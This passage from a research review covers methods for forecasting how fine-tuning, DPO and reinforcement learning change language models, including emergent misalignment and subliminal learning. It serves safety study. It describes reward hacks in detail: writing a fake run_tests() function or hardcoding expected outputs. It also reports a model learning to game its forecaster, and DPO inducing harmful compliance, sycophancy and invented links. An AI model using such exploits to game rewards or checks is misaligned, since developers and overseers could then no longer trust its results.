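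After many such steps, the model should be able to read examples from a new dataset and answer as if it had already been fine-tuned on them. Qiu expected this to work partly because language models seem to have a limited number of characters that fine-tuning can bring out, and a model might learn which data brings out which.

The main experiment used 100 subjects, half for training and half for testing. Pairing the fine-tuning examples from each of the 50 training subjects with questions from each of the same 50 gives 2,500 pairs. This takes only 50 fine-tuning runs, because each fine-tuned copy can answer questions about all the subjects. Qiu then tested the model on pairs in which the examples, the question or both came from subjects it had not seen. A language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the forecast error was the gap between the ratings for the predicted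 answers and for those the fine-tuned copy actually gave.

Qiu compared this error with the errors of three simpler forecasts. The first was the untrained model's answer to the same examples. The second was the average result for the test subject across all fine-tuned copies, regardless of their training data. The third was the average result for the training data, regardless of the test subject. The two averages are hard to beat because they use the results of real fine-tuning runs.

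With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the method's forecasts were less accurate than both averages. Much of the error came from predicting the wrong overall level of harmfulness. When Qiu measured only how well the forecasts tracked differences between cases, the method did better than the average for the training data but still worse than the average for the test subject. The test-subject average tracked the differences almost perfectly, which means that the choice of training data hardly affected the results. This left little for a forecaster to predict, so we can learn little about the method from this failure.

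With Qwen-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the method beat all the simpler forecasts on all three kinds of unseen pair. This is the most encouraging result so far for self-forecasts of fine-tuning, but the case is an easy one. Anyone who knows that harmful advice in one subject leads to harmful advice in others can make a decent forecast for any new subject, and Qiu did not test whether the model could forecast better than a person.

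The next experiment therefore used trivial preferences and habits, such as how many books a person reads or how they apologise. Qiu hoped training on one of these would affect the others in ways nobody could guess. The method also did well here, with a 14-billion-parameter model, but the effects were partly guessable. For example, a model that learned to say it dreamed of being an artist became more likely to say it handled stress through creative activities.

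A model trained to forecast the effects of fine-tuning can go wrong on subjects outside its training. Qiu fine-tuned a model to use the old German names of cities that are now in Poland, such as Danzig. When asked which country suffers most from aggression, this model named Poland, and when asked which country is too aggressive, it named Germany. A model not trained to forecast, given the fine-tuning examples in its prompt, answered Ukraine and Russia. The model trained to forecast had practised only on unrelated subjects. It had learned to change its answers in response to the examples, but it changed them to the wrong countries, Belgium and Montenegro.

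Qiu wanted to test the method on effects that would surprise people, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The attempts included nine cases from earlier research and datasets based on historical figures, political personas and personality traits. Qiu suspected that the models were too small. However, Ye and colleagues found datasets that have surprising effects on a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of them also affect one of 14 billion, which suggests that size was not the problem. Searching deliberately for such effects may work better than adapting known examples. Researchers could now train Qiu's forecaster on some of Ye and colleagues' datasets and test it on the rest.

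Even a good result on that test wouldn't show self-knowledge. Qiu did not train a second model on the same 2,500 pairs to forecast the first, so the 4-billion-parameter model may have learned how fine-tuning works in general, without drawing on any information about itself. The test also has the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar describe. The correct answers come from fine-tuned copies of the original model, but each training step changes the forecaster's own weights, so by the end it is forecasting for a model slightly different from itself.

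### What would change for reinforcement learning

All these forecasters read examples of the text that will shape the model. In RL, that text is the model's own rollouts, and most of them don't exist before the run. Scored rollouts from the starting model resemble the data for only the first update. The maths recipe that Khursheed and colleagues used had 60 updates of 1,024 rollouts each. Harmful answers to maths-form requests were rare at the start of that run and common by the end, so an auditor who read only the starting model's rollouts would have seen few of the answers that later updates reinforced.

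The forecaster would also need the rewards, because the same rollouts can make a model more or less honest depending on which ones score higher. A fine-tuning dataset is a list of answers to imitate, so its content already indicates the direction of the change. For reinforcement learning, the auditor in the decomposed forecaster would have to compare high-scoring rollouts with low-scoring ones and judge what a model would learn from the difference.

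The weights in the formula would probably also need to change. They come from fine-tuning runs in which a bad dataset often caused several kinds of failure. In RL, misconduct may spread less, or spread differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the version of Claude that Anthropic trained on its worst environments misbehaved on graded tasks and hardly anywhere else, and the models in the study by Khursheed and colleagues showed almost no egregious emergent misalignment. But Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which RL with reward hacking did cause broad misalignment. A forecaster fitted only to fine-tuning results has no data on which of these outcomes is more common in RL.

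Qiu's method could in principle be applied to RL. The copy in the second step would be trained with RL instead of fine-tuned on examples, and the prompt would contain tasks, scoring rules and a sample of scored rollouts in place of the examples. The obstacle is the amount of training required. Fifty subjects would need 50 RL runs, or 150 if researchers did each one three times to allow for chance, and each run would have to be long enough for its side effects to appear.

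Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasts for RL could use early checkpoints, so that developers would not have to complete every run. A checkpoint provides rollouts from a model that has already begun to change, so the forecaster no longer has to predict all of them. But this requires some training before the forecast, and a behaviour that grows slowly at first may still be too rare to notice.

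## Forecasting reinforcement-learning runs

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model to predict how an RL run would change its own behaviour and then checked the prediction against the finished run. Chen and colleagues included self-forecasts in their SFT test because a model might have privileged knowledge of how its own weights would change. A model could also have such knowledge about changes from RL.

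So far, researchers have forecast RL runs without asking the model being trained to predict its own behaviour. Some asked language models to predict the scores of other models' runs. Others simulated the spread of reward hacking, or used the first part of a run to calculate its final weights. These results show how well a forecaster without self-knowledge can predict RL, and a model's self-forecast is useful only if it adds information that these methods don't provide.

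### Reading the start of a run

Engineers often watch the first part of a training run and stop it if the curve looks unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the rest of the curve. Its benchmark has 682 real training runs, including 150 RL runs from more than twenty public sources. For each run, a language model gets the log of the first 20%, the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code. It then predicts the logged value at eight later points, the last at the end of the run.

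The baseline for skill is a forecast that repeats the last observed value. On the 133 RL runs whose curves changed after the first 20%, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.35, while the best curve fitter, which used only the numbers in the log, scored 0.13. Curve fitters did nearly as well as language models on pretraining and fine-tuning (0.62 against 0.66), where the loss usually falls smoothly and the start of the curve contains most of the information needed to predict the rest. RL rewards are much noisier. Skill at forecasting one kind of run didn't carry over to the other, as Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but did worse than the baseline on RL (−0.15).

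About a third of Claude's lead over the curve fitter came from reading about the experiment. Without the description and code, Claude's skill on RL was 0.33. The text can explain why a curve is flat at the start. Many runs begin with a warm-up, when the step size is still small, so a flat curve at that point doesn't mean that the model has stopped learning. But in a separate test on 200 runs, neither the description nor the code consistently improved forecasts that already used the curve and the numerical settings, because the text was rarely specific to the run.

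A specific description of a training change can help models a great deal in predicting its effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a set of small models from scratch and changed the code for half of them so that part of the network stopped learning at step 150. The observed part of each run ended before that step, so the early curves contained no sign of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the cutoff was right 46% of the time. These were pretraining runs, where the effects of such changes are well documented, but the task resembles forecasting before training because the forecasting models had to work out the effect from the description alone.

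RL forecasting is harder to learn from public logs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on up to 8,727 past runs, and the best of these matched the strongest language models at predicting loss curves. On RL runs, the fine-tuned models did worse than the baseline, and more training data made them worse still. With only the curve and settings as input, a 9-billion-parameter model's skill fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as the training set grew. A later version reached 0.22 on a different set of RL runs.

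No method reliably identified runs that were about to fail, meaning that their training would break down. The best language models distinguished failing from healthy runs with an AUROC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the planned run away. When it was 10% away, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.67. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the language models caught 36% of the failures and a statistical method caught 41%. A threshold on one logged quantity did better, but 38 of the 100 failures had been defined using that same quantity.

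These are all forecasts of other models' logged curves, mostly reward curves, which don't show how a model earns its reward. In the worked example, the average reward rises from 0.31 to 0.93 as the exploit's share grows from 2% to 90%. A forecaster could predict that rise exactly without identifying the exploit, and a developer would probably read the forecast as good news. The method also can't be used until a fifth of the run is over, and by then the model may have picked up the habit that the developers wanted to avoid.

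### Predicting an experiment before it runs

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts made before any training takes place. A language model was given a description of a standard training recipe and a proposed change to it, and predicted how much the change would raise or lower a benchmark score. One of the nine settings was an RL run that teaches programming to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The forecaster, Claude Opus 5, predicted the results of 115 experiments, with or without the results of 34 earlier ones in its prompt.

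| Forecaster | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation with the real results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no earlier results | 5.98 | 0.48 |
| Results of the most similar earlier experiments | 5.45 | 0.29 |
| Linear regression on the earlier results | 5.02 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the earlier results | 4.17 | 0.62 |

Claude knew enough about RL in general to rank the experiments as well as a regression that used 34 real results. It was worse at predicting the size of the effects. Seeing the earlier results improved both kinds of forecast and helped Claude choose experiments. When it picked three of sixteen candidates, its best pick fell short of the best candidate by an average of 2.20 points without the earlier results and 0.83 points with them. Random picks fell short by 4.16 points.

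Producing the earlier results takes a lot of computing, with each experiment in this setting taking about 400 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI training. Even so, they may improve forecasts more than a stronger forecasting model would. In one of the pretraining settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models and found that the weakest one with earlier results ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest one without them. If RL is similar, a model that forecasts its own run from the description alone may be less accurate than a weaker outside model with results from past runs. Wang and colleagues tested whether results from one setting help in another only for pretraining, so it is unknown whether they would help across RL settings.

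Forecasts like these can become less accurate when developers use them to search for the best recipe. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to pretraining and rewarded it according to the gains that GPT-6 Sol predicted. GPT-6 Sol, which based its predictions on 100 real experiments, at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. After the model had trained for 128 steps, that fell to 37%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. One of these, an optimiser change that was actually harmful, rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for the NanoChat family of models.

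The researchers largely prevented this by periodically running the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the results to the forecaster's prompt. Accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%. Lin and colleagues leave RL and other later stages of training to future work, but a developer who compares hundreds of RL recipes and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk could run into the same problem, because the lowest forecast may be the one with the largest error.

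### Simulating the spread of reward hacking

*SimHack* comes closest to forecasting misbehaviour from RL. It introduces a simulator that predicts the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward. The researchers used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution, but isn't given the function. It can therefore write its own version, and a solution that passes this version gets the same reward as one that passes the real tests. In a second environment, a program can earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, so the model can write the expected outputs into the program, as in the worked example.

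The simulator contains no language model. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. A simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities. For the first environment, they sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from the untrained model and labelled every answer automatically.
2. The simulator draws a batch. The training recipe determines which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets, and the simulator draws the outcome of each rollout at random from the current probabilities. A rare hack may or may not appear.
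3. It weights each outcome by its advantage, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all problems, including those that were not in the batch.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the planned end of the run. It then returns to the starting probabilities and simulates the run again with new random draws.

The researchers simulated each recipe 100 times, which gives a range of possible onsets with a probability for each.

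The fourth step is the part that the simulator has to learn. For each problem, it tracks how far the log-odds of a hack, compared with "anything else", have moved since the start of the run. If Δ is this movement and η the step size, then one update, without a smoothing term that the researchers also use, is

new Δ = Δ + η × (A × Δ + b).

The term b is the direct effect of the current batch, and A strengthens or weakens the change so far. Both depend on the outcomes for every problem in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on another. A second equation of the same form tracks correct solutions. Suppose a problem starts with 30% correct solutions, 2% hacks and 68% other answers. If Δ reaches 2 for hacks and is still 0 for correct solutions, the probability of a hack rises to 13%.

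The simulator uses finished runs, called reference runs, to estimate how strongly the problems affect one another. It assigns each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences other problems and one for how it responds to them. It then adjusts these numbers until the equation reproduces the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. The numbers replace the gradient overlaps in the theory of spillover.

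In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe, and then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between the predicted and real onsets was 0.85. For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others. Those predictions were off by 23.5%, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

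The simulator can beat real training runs because it can use 100 simulated runs, while a median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, since onset varies a lot between runs with the same recipe. With enough real runs of each recipe, the real ones would presumably be more accurate. One recipe, which has a low learning rate, lowers the average error of both methods. Both predicted its onset with no error, probably because hacking never reached 50% (in such cases the researchers record the last step of the run as the onset). Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator did worse than the real runs on only one recipe, and only slightly.

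The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The first step also requires sampling about a million answers for 992 problems, roughly as many as twenty average runs of the larger model would generate. Developers have to do this only once for each starting model, so the simulator saves the most compute when they want to compare many recipes.

The researchers used the simulator to find a safer order for the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them, and trained the larger model with the four that looked best. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, such as random order or easiest problems first. The model also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began. The researchers don't report real runs for the designs that looked worse in the simulation, so some of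 the delay may be due to their own ideas about what makes a good order rather than to the simulator.

The common practice of starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in the run, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This fits the calculation for GRPO, in which an exploit gains much more on tasks that the model rarely solves legitimately. Hacking also began earlier with more rollouts per problem, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack.

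The simulator can forecast only hacks that someone has defined and that a program can detect. If a model found a new trick, the program would label it as "correct" or "anything else", and the forecast would miss it. The recipes must also draw on the same pool of problems as the reference runs, because the simulator has no estimate of a new problem's influence. Someone must already have done RL in that environment, although that earlier run can use a smaller model. The evidence so far covers two closely related models and two deliberate flaws, with detailed results for only one of the flaws. It also covers only behaviour on the training problems, so a forecast does not show whether the model will cheat elsewhere.

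The method would also work with outcomes other than these three. To forecast the effect in the Gemini case, researchers could count hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning separately from those that aren't. They would need reference runs in which the scoring covered the reasoning. The models in *SimHack* had their reasoning mode switched off, so nobody knows how well this would work.

### Extrapolating the weights

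Developers can also stop a run early and estimate what the weights would have become with more training. Most of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are tables of numbers. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) calculated how each matrix had changed since the start of RL training and kept only the largest component of that change, which can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Adding only these components to the starting model recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The components also changed almost linearly during training. The researchers found neither property in models trained with SFT.

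Cai and colleagues used this to predict the end of a run from its beginning. After 40% of a GRPO run, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3% on six reasoning benchmarks. Extrapolation raised the average to 49.4%, close to the 51.5% that the model reached after the full run. After 10% of the run, extrapolation gave only 43.4%.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed less of the run. They saved the weights after every update and found the direction in which each matrix had moved the most. They then fitted a straight line to the distance each matrix had moved in that direction and extended the line to the end of the run. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems.

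| Model | Before RL | Share of the run used | Method of Cai and colleagues | Method of Wei and colleagues | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 15% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 15% | 80.7% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 20% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

When the fit was a polynomial instead of a straight line, the predicted model solved fewer than 1% of the problems by step 300.

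In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 RL settings and found that the weights and the log-probabilities of tokens both changed in nearly straight lines. They suggest this happens because the reward contains so little information about each token. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so it penalises good steps in failed solutions and rewards bad steps in successful ones. Over many rollouts these errors mostly cancel out, leaving a steady push towards the most common kinds of success. The researchers also prove that, if the weights move only a little, each update's direction stays close to the average gradient of the starting model's own successful answers.

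This approach appeals to overseers mainly because it produces a working model. Developers could run all their safety tests on the predicted model without deciding in advance which behaviour to look for. Nobody seems to have tried this. All three studies measured performance on reasoning tasks such as maths and programming, and a model can match the full run's maths score without matching its other behaviour.

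Behaviours that start out rare could be especially hard to forecast. In the worked example, exploits make up only about 6% of the starting model's successful answers, so training at first pushes mostly towards honest work. The exploit's share reaches 90% after about 51 updates. A developer who fitted a straight line to the log-odds over the first 19 updates would have forecast 12% for update 51. A real model has far more weights than this example and may behave differently, but the good results on maths don't rule out such a mistake, because a straight line should work best on maths problems that the model already solves fairly often.

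### What a self-forecast could add

The methods differ in what developers have to supply and in what they learn from the result.

| Method | What developers must supply | What the method predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the start of a run | The first 20% of the log, the settings and a description | The rest of the logged curve |
| Predicting a proposed experiment | A description of the change, and ideally results from earlier experiments | The change in a benchmark score |
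| Simulating reward hacking | Finished runs in the same environment, a hack detector and many samples from the starting model | When a known hack will become dominant |
| Extrapolating the weights | Saved weights from the first 15–40% of the run | A model that developers can test |
| Log-odds equation | A few dozen groups of scored rollouts and one finished run | The change in a chosen behaviour |
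| Counting successful groups | Samples from the starting model, and earlier runs to set the threshold | Whether the model will learn a rare behaviour |
| Self-forecast | The planned recipe | Any behaviour that developers ask about, with unknown accuracy |

A self-forecast requires the least preparation, so the case for it is strongest in a new environment where nobody has done any RL yet. Even there, an outside model could also make a forecast from the recipe. Claude's rank correlation of 0.48 without earlier results suggests that general knowledge of RL is enough for a rough ranking, at least of benchmark gains.

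Asking a model to name behaviours that training might encourage may be a more promising use of its predictions. The simulator, the log-odds equation and the count by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues all require someone to have thought of the behaviour first. Before the run that taught Claude Mythos Preview to add excessive warnings, developers might have asked the model which habits a reward for honesty could encourage. If it had suggested excessive warnings, they could have written a detector, measured the habit in a sample of scored rollouts, and used the log-odds equation to make a numerical forecast. The model would have needed only to include the right habit in its list, not to estimate its probability accurately. A different model might have produced the same list, so developers would have to ask both to find out whether the model's own answer adds anything.

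A model's own answer could also help with behaviours too rare to sample. If a model hacks a particular problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 1,024 samples will contain no hacks. The simulator can't work with a probability of zero, so it substitutes a small positive number. The model's own estimate could be a better substitute if it were accurate for rare behaviours. But models' reports of even their common tendencies have been poor, and a report of such a rare one would be hard to check.

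The runs behind *SimHack* could support a first test of RL self-forecasts without any new training. The researchers plan to release the records of 325 runs, with every rollout and its label. Asking Qwen3-4B which of the eight recipes leads to hacking first would be a poor test of self-knowledge. All eight runs start from the same model, so knowing its own tendencies would help it little in ranking the recipes. With only eight recipes, a rank correlation would also have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

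A better question would be which of the 992 problems the model will be hacking at a given point in the run. The answer can differ between models, and 992 problems are enough for a meaningful score. Researchers could ask Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B to predict this for their own runs and for each other's, with the same recipe and starting rates in the prompt. If each model predicted its own hacks better than the other model did, this would be the first evidence of privileged access to the effects of RL. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because models this small may be unable to make such forecasts at all.

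## Predicting training effects from the model's activations

A self-forecast can fail even when the model contains the relevant information, because the model also has to put that information into words. Researchers can skip this step by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A language model has a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token, often several thousand. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the text.

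Activations do contain information about present behaviour. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), simple classifiers that used a model's activations on a prompt could often predict what the model would do before it wrote anything. They failed when the prediction required knowledge the model lacked. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-assessments carried some information about their behaviour, but the direction of the relationship differed between models. They take this as a sign that models have the information but garble it when they report it.

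Forecasting a training effect is harder, because the weights will change. Researchers have therefore combined the untrained model's activations with the training data.

### Adding the average activation of the data

Fine-tuning can give a model preferences that no reader would expect from the data. In one experiment, researchers tell a model to love pandas and have it write lists of numbers. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists then often prefers pandas too. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects without training, a task they call Data2Behavior. Their method has three steps:

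1. Run the untrained model on the n training examples, record the activations h(i) at the last token of each example i, and average them: H = (1/n) × Σ h(i). Each layer has its own average.
2. Ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the average to its activations a in every layer while it answers: new a = a + α × H. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
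3. Repeat this for many answers. The share that mention pandas is the forecast.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason this might work. A steering vector is a set of values that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning mostly teaches a model to behave as if someone had added such a vector. For each of 16 animals, they calculated a vector from how the activations changed when the model was instructed to love that animal. The vector's effect on the model before fine-tuning predicted how strongly fine-tuning would transfer the preference (a correlation of 0.75). But a developer who has only the number lists used for fine-tuning doesn't know the instruction, so can't calculate this vector. Wang and colleagues instead used the average of the data, which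 also reflects its other features, such as being made up of numbers.

The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the rise, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. The average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change, so the skill was only 0.12. Still, the method detected some sign of the preferences in the data, while a keyword filter and GPT-4o found none, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning.

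Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. According to their appendix, the best result comes from the strength that brings out the behaviour most while the model still writes coherently. If they had instead picked the result closest to the true outcome, it would hardly be a prediction. The reported results fit the appendix's rule. For one safety dataset, α = 1 gave 46.9%, close to the true 44.9%, but the reported forecast is the 52.1% from α = 2.

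Choosing the highest rate biases the forecasts upwards. The range includes α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate can't be below the starting rate. The method therefore could not have forecast the fall for New York. There is also a limit to how high a rate it can forecast, because strong injections make the model write nonsense. At α = 3, the model named Reagan in at most 12% of answers. A fairer test would be to choose α using some datasets and keep it fixed for others.

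Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York to 0.8%, 2.6 points below its level after fine-tuning on the biased data, so the fall was not specific to the biased data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data without any preference can shift such rates, and that the starting rate strongly predicts how unstable they are.

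Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to attack prompts after full fine-tuning on each of four datasets. The rate was 40.8% before fine-tuning and rose in all four cases, as forecast. The method's average error was 4.0 points, against 4.2 for a forecast of no change. It also predicted that two sets of ordinary instructions would raise the rate more than two sets of programming examples, but the programming examples raised it more.

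### Where emergent misalignment will appear

Li and colleagues used activations to predict which questions would bring out emergent misalignment. They ran the untrained model on the prompts in the fine-tuning data, recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt in a middle layer, and averaged them to find the centre of the data. They then calculated each test question's distance from this centre:

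distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 when they match exactly in direction. GPT-5.4 rated how evil the answers given after fine-tuning were, from 0 to 100. The earlier rank correlation of −0.73 is between these ratings and the distances.

This figure overstates how predictable a single question is. Li and colleagues sorted the 822 questions by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise. They also chose the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three advice datasets, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the data, so distance may partly measure how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer. They found no strong link between open-endedness and distance for insecure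 code, so that explanation doesn't work there.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to predict a fine-tuned model's alignment score on each question from the model's activations before fine-tuning. On questions not used for fitting, it explained 20–50% of the variation in scores. This approach needs scores from a finished run, so by itself it can't forecast a new one.

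Developers can calculate distance before training, but they can't use it to predict whether the run will cause misalignment. The main version uses only the prompts, so good and bad answers to the same medical questions would produce identical distances. Distance also doesn't show which models are susceptible, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It is more useful for choosing test questions when developers already have reason to suspect the data.

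Even then, small changes in wording can make it fail. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, but the evil ratings for different versions of the same question varied widely, and distance did not predict the differences. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's ratings predicted them fairly well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but it too requires a finished run.

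Researchers disagree about what in the untrained model produces emergent misalignment. One theory is that different kinds of bad data activate the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found that the direction in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice was similar to the one in a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but not to the one in a model fine-tuned on insecure code (−0.04). In the medical-advice model, removing the medical-advice direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

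*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) presents evidence for a shared structure. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf had it process the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and compared the activations. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking the shared directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The two studies may be compatible, because Nadaf looked for the structure before fine-tuning and Li and colleagues compared directions afterwards.

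Nadaf also tested a forecast based on the first update's expected effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. Across questions, the forecast correlated at 0.77–0.80 with the actual change over as many as 375 updates, but the correlation mostly reflected how easily each preference moves under any training. The forecast ranked insecure code as more dangerous than the same code presented as teaching material, but models trained on the teaching material later wrote slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%, compared with 1.8–5.2%).

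### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

Preference training is closer to RL than SFT is. A preference dataset has a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in RL, the effect depends on how the better answers differ from the worse ones. But in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, all the answers exist before training, so a forecaster doesn't have to predict new rollouts.

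Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder to predict the effects of DPO. This is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusals or web links. The researchers recorded which features were active in the chosen and rejected answers, and grouped similar features and similar pairs of answers. For each combination they calculated

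score = average of (chosen − rejected) inside the group − the same average outside it.

Suppose that in 100 pairs about sensitive topics, a feature for links is active only in the chosen answer 40 times and only in the rejected answer 10 times. The average difference is (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30. If the average in the rest of the dataset is 0.05, the score is 0.25, which suggests that training will teach the model to add links on those topics. Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset matters because chosen answers may activate more features everywhere, for example because they are longer. A language model then describes each group in words.

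The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and compared the changes in its features with the forecasts. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation when the researchers looked for patterns across the whole dataset, and 58% when they looked at particular kinds of prompt. They attribute the lower figure to how rare each kind is, often only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

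Some of the forecasts concerned behaviour developers would want to know about. As predicted from the data, DPO made the model comply with more harmful requests on standard safety tests. It also made the model flatter users who proposed dubious physics theories, and add more links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. Sycophancy in general barely changed, so an ordinary sycophancy test would have missed the physics problem. Bhalla and colleagues present these as some of the most striking cases they found. Without a count of failed forecasts, a developer can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

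Goodfire, the company behind this research, is building the method into its model-development platform. *Predictive Data Debugging* claims to predict which behaviours "RL" will amplify, but the tests it describes used DPO. It lists RL with checkable rewards and online training as future work. Goodfire also argues that having a language model read the data gives only a guess about what another model will learn, whereas activations let researchers measure this directly. It doesn't compare the two approaches, and someone still has to interpret the measured features.

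For RL, developers could compare high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts from the starting model in the same way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, which gives some reason to expect this comparison to work early in a run. Injection might also imitate RL. In image and video generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) recovered most of the gain from RL by adding vectors to the activations, but it fitted those vectors to models that had already gone through RL.

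### Activations or a direct question?

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Must someone name the behaviour first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | A model that can answer questions, and a description of the run | One or more answers | Yes for a probability, but the model can also suggest behaviours |
| Injecting the average activation | Activations and training examples | Generating answers to the test questions | Yes |
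| Distance from the training data | Activations and training prompts | One pass over the training and test prompts | Yes |
| Comparing features of chosen and rejected answers | Activations, a sparse autoencoder and preference data | Training the autoencoder and processing the dataset | No |

Companies can read their own models' activations, so the need for access mainly restricts outside auditors. Chen and colleagues could not apply the injection method to the proprietary models in their benchmark. Their closest substitute was the model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, which had an AUROC of 0.410 by itself.

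Activation-based methods take more compute than asking the model a question, but usually much less than a training run. On one GPU, Wang and colleagues needed 449 seconds to forecast the panda preference in Qwen3-14B and 2,519 seconds to fine-tune the model. For Gemma-3-12B, the times were 708 and 7,371 seconds. As few as four examples were enough to show that the preference for Reagan would rise, but every example in that dataset came from a model told to admire him, and the forecast would be harder if ordinary data were mixed in.

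Subliminal learning can be predicted with even less compute, from the strength of the preference in the model that wrote the training data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this strength explained 73.8% of the variation in how models ranked by the strength of the preference they acquired. A developer can use this predictor only with access to the model that wrote the data and a particular preference in mind.

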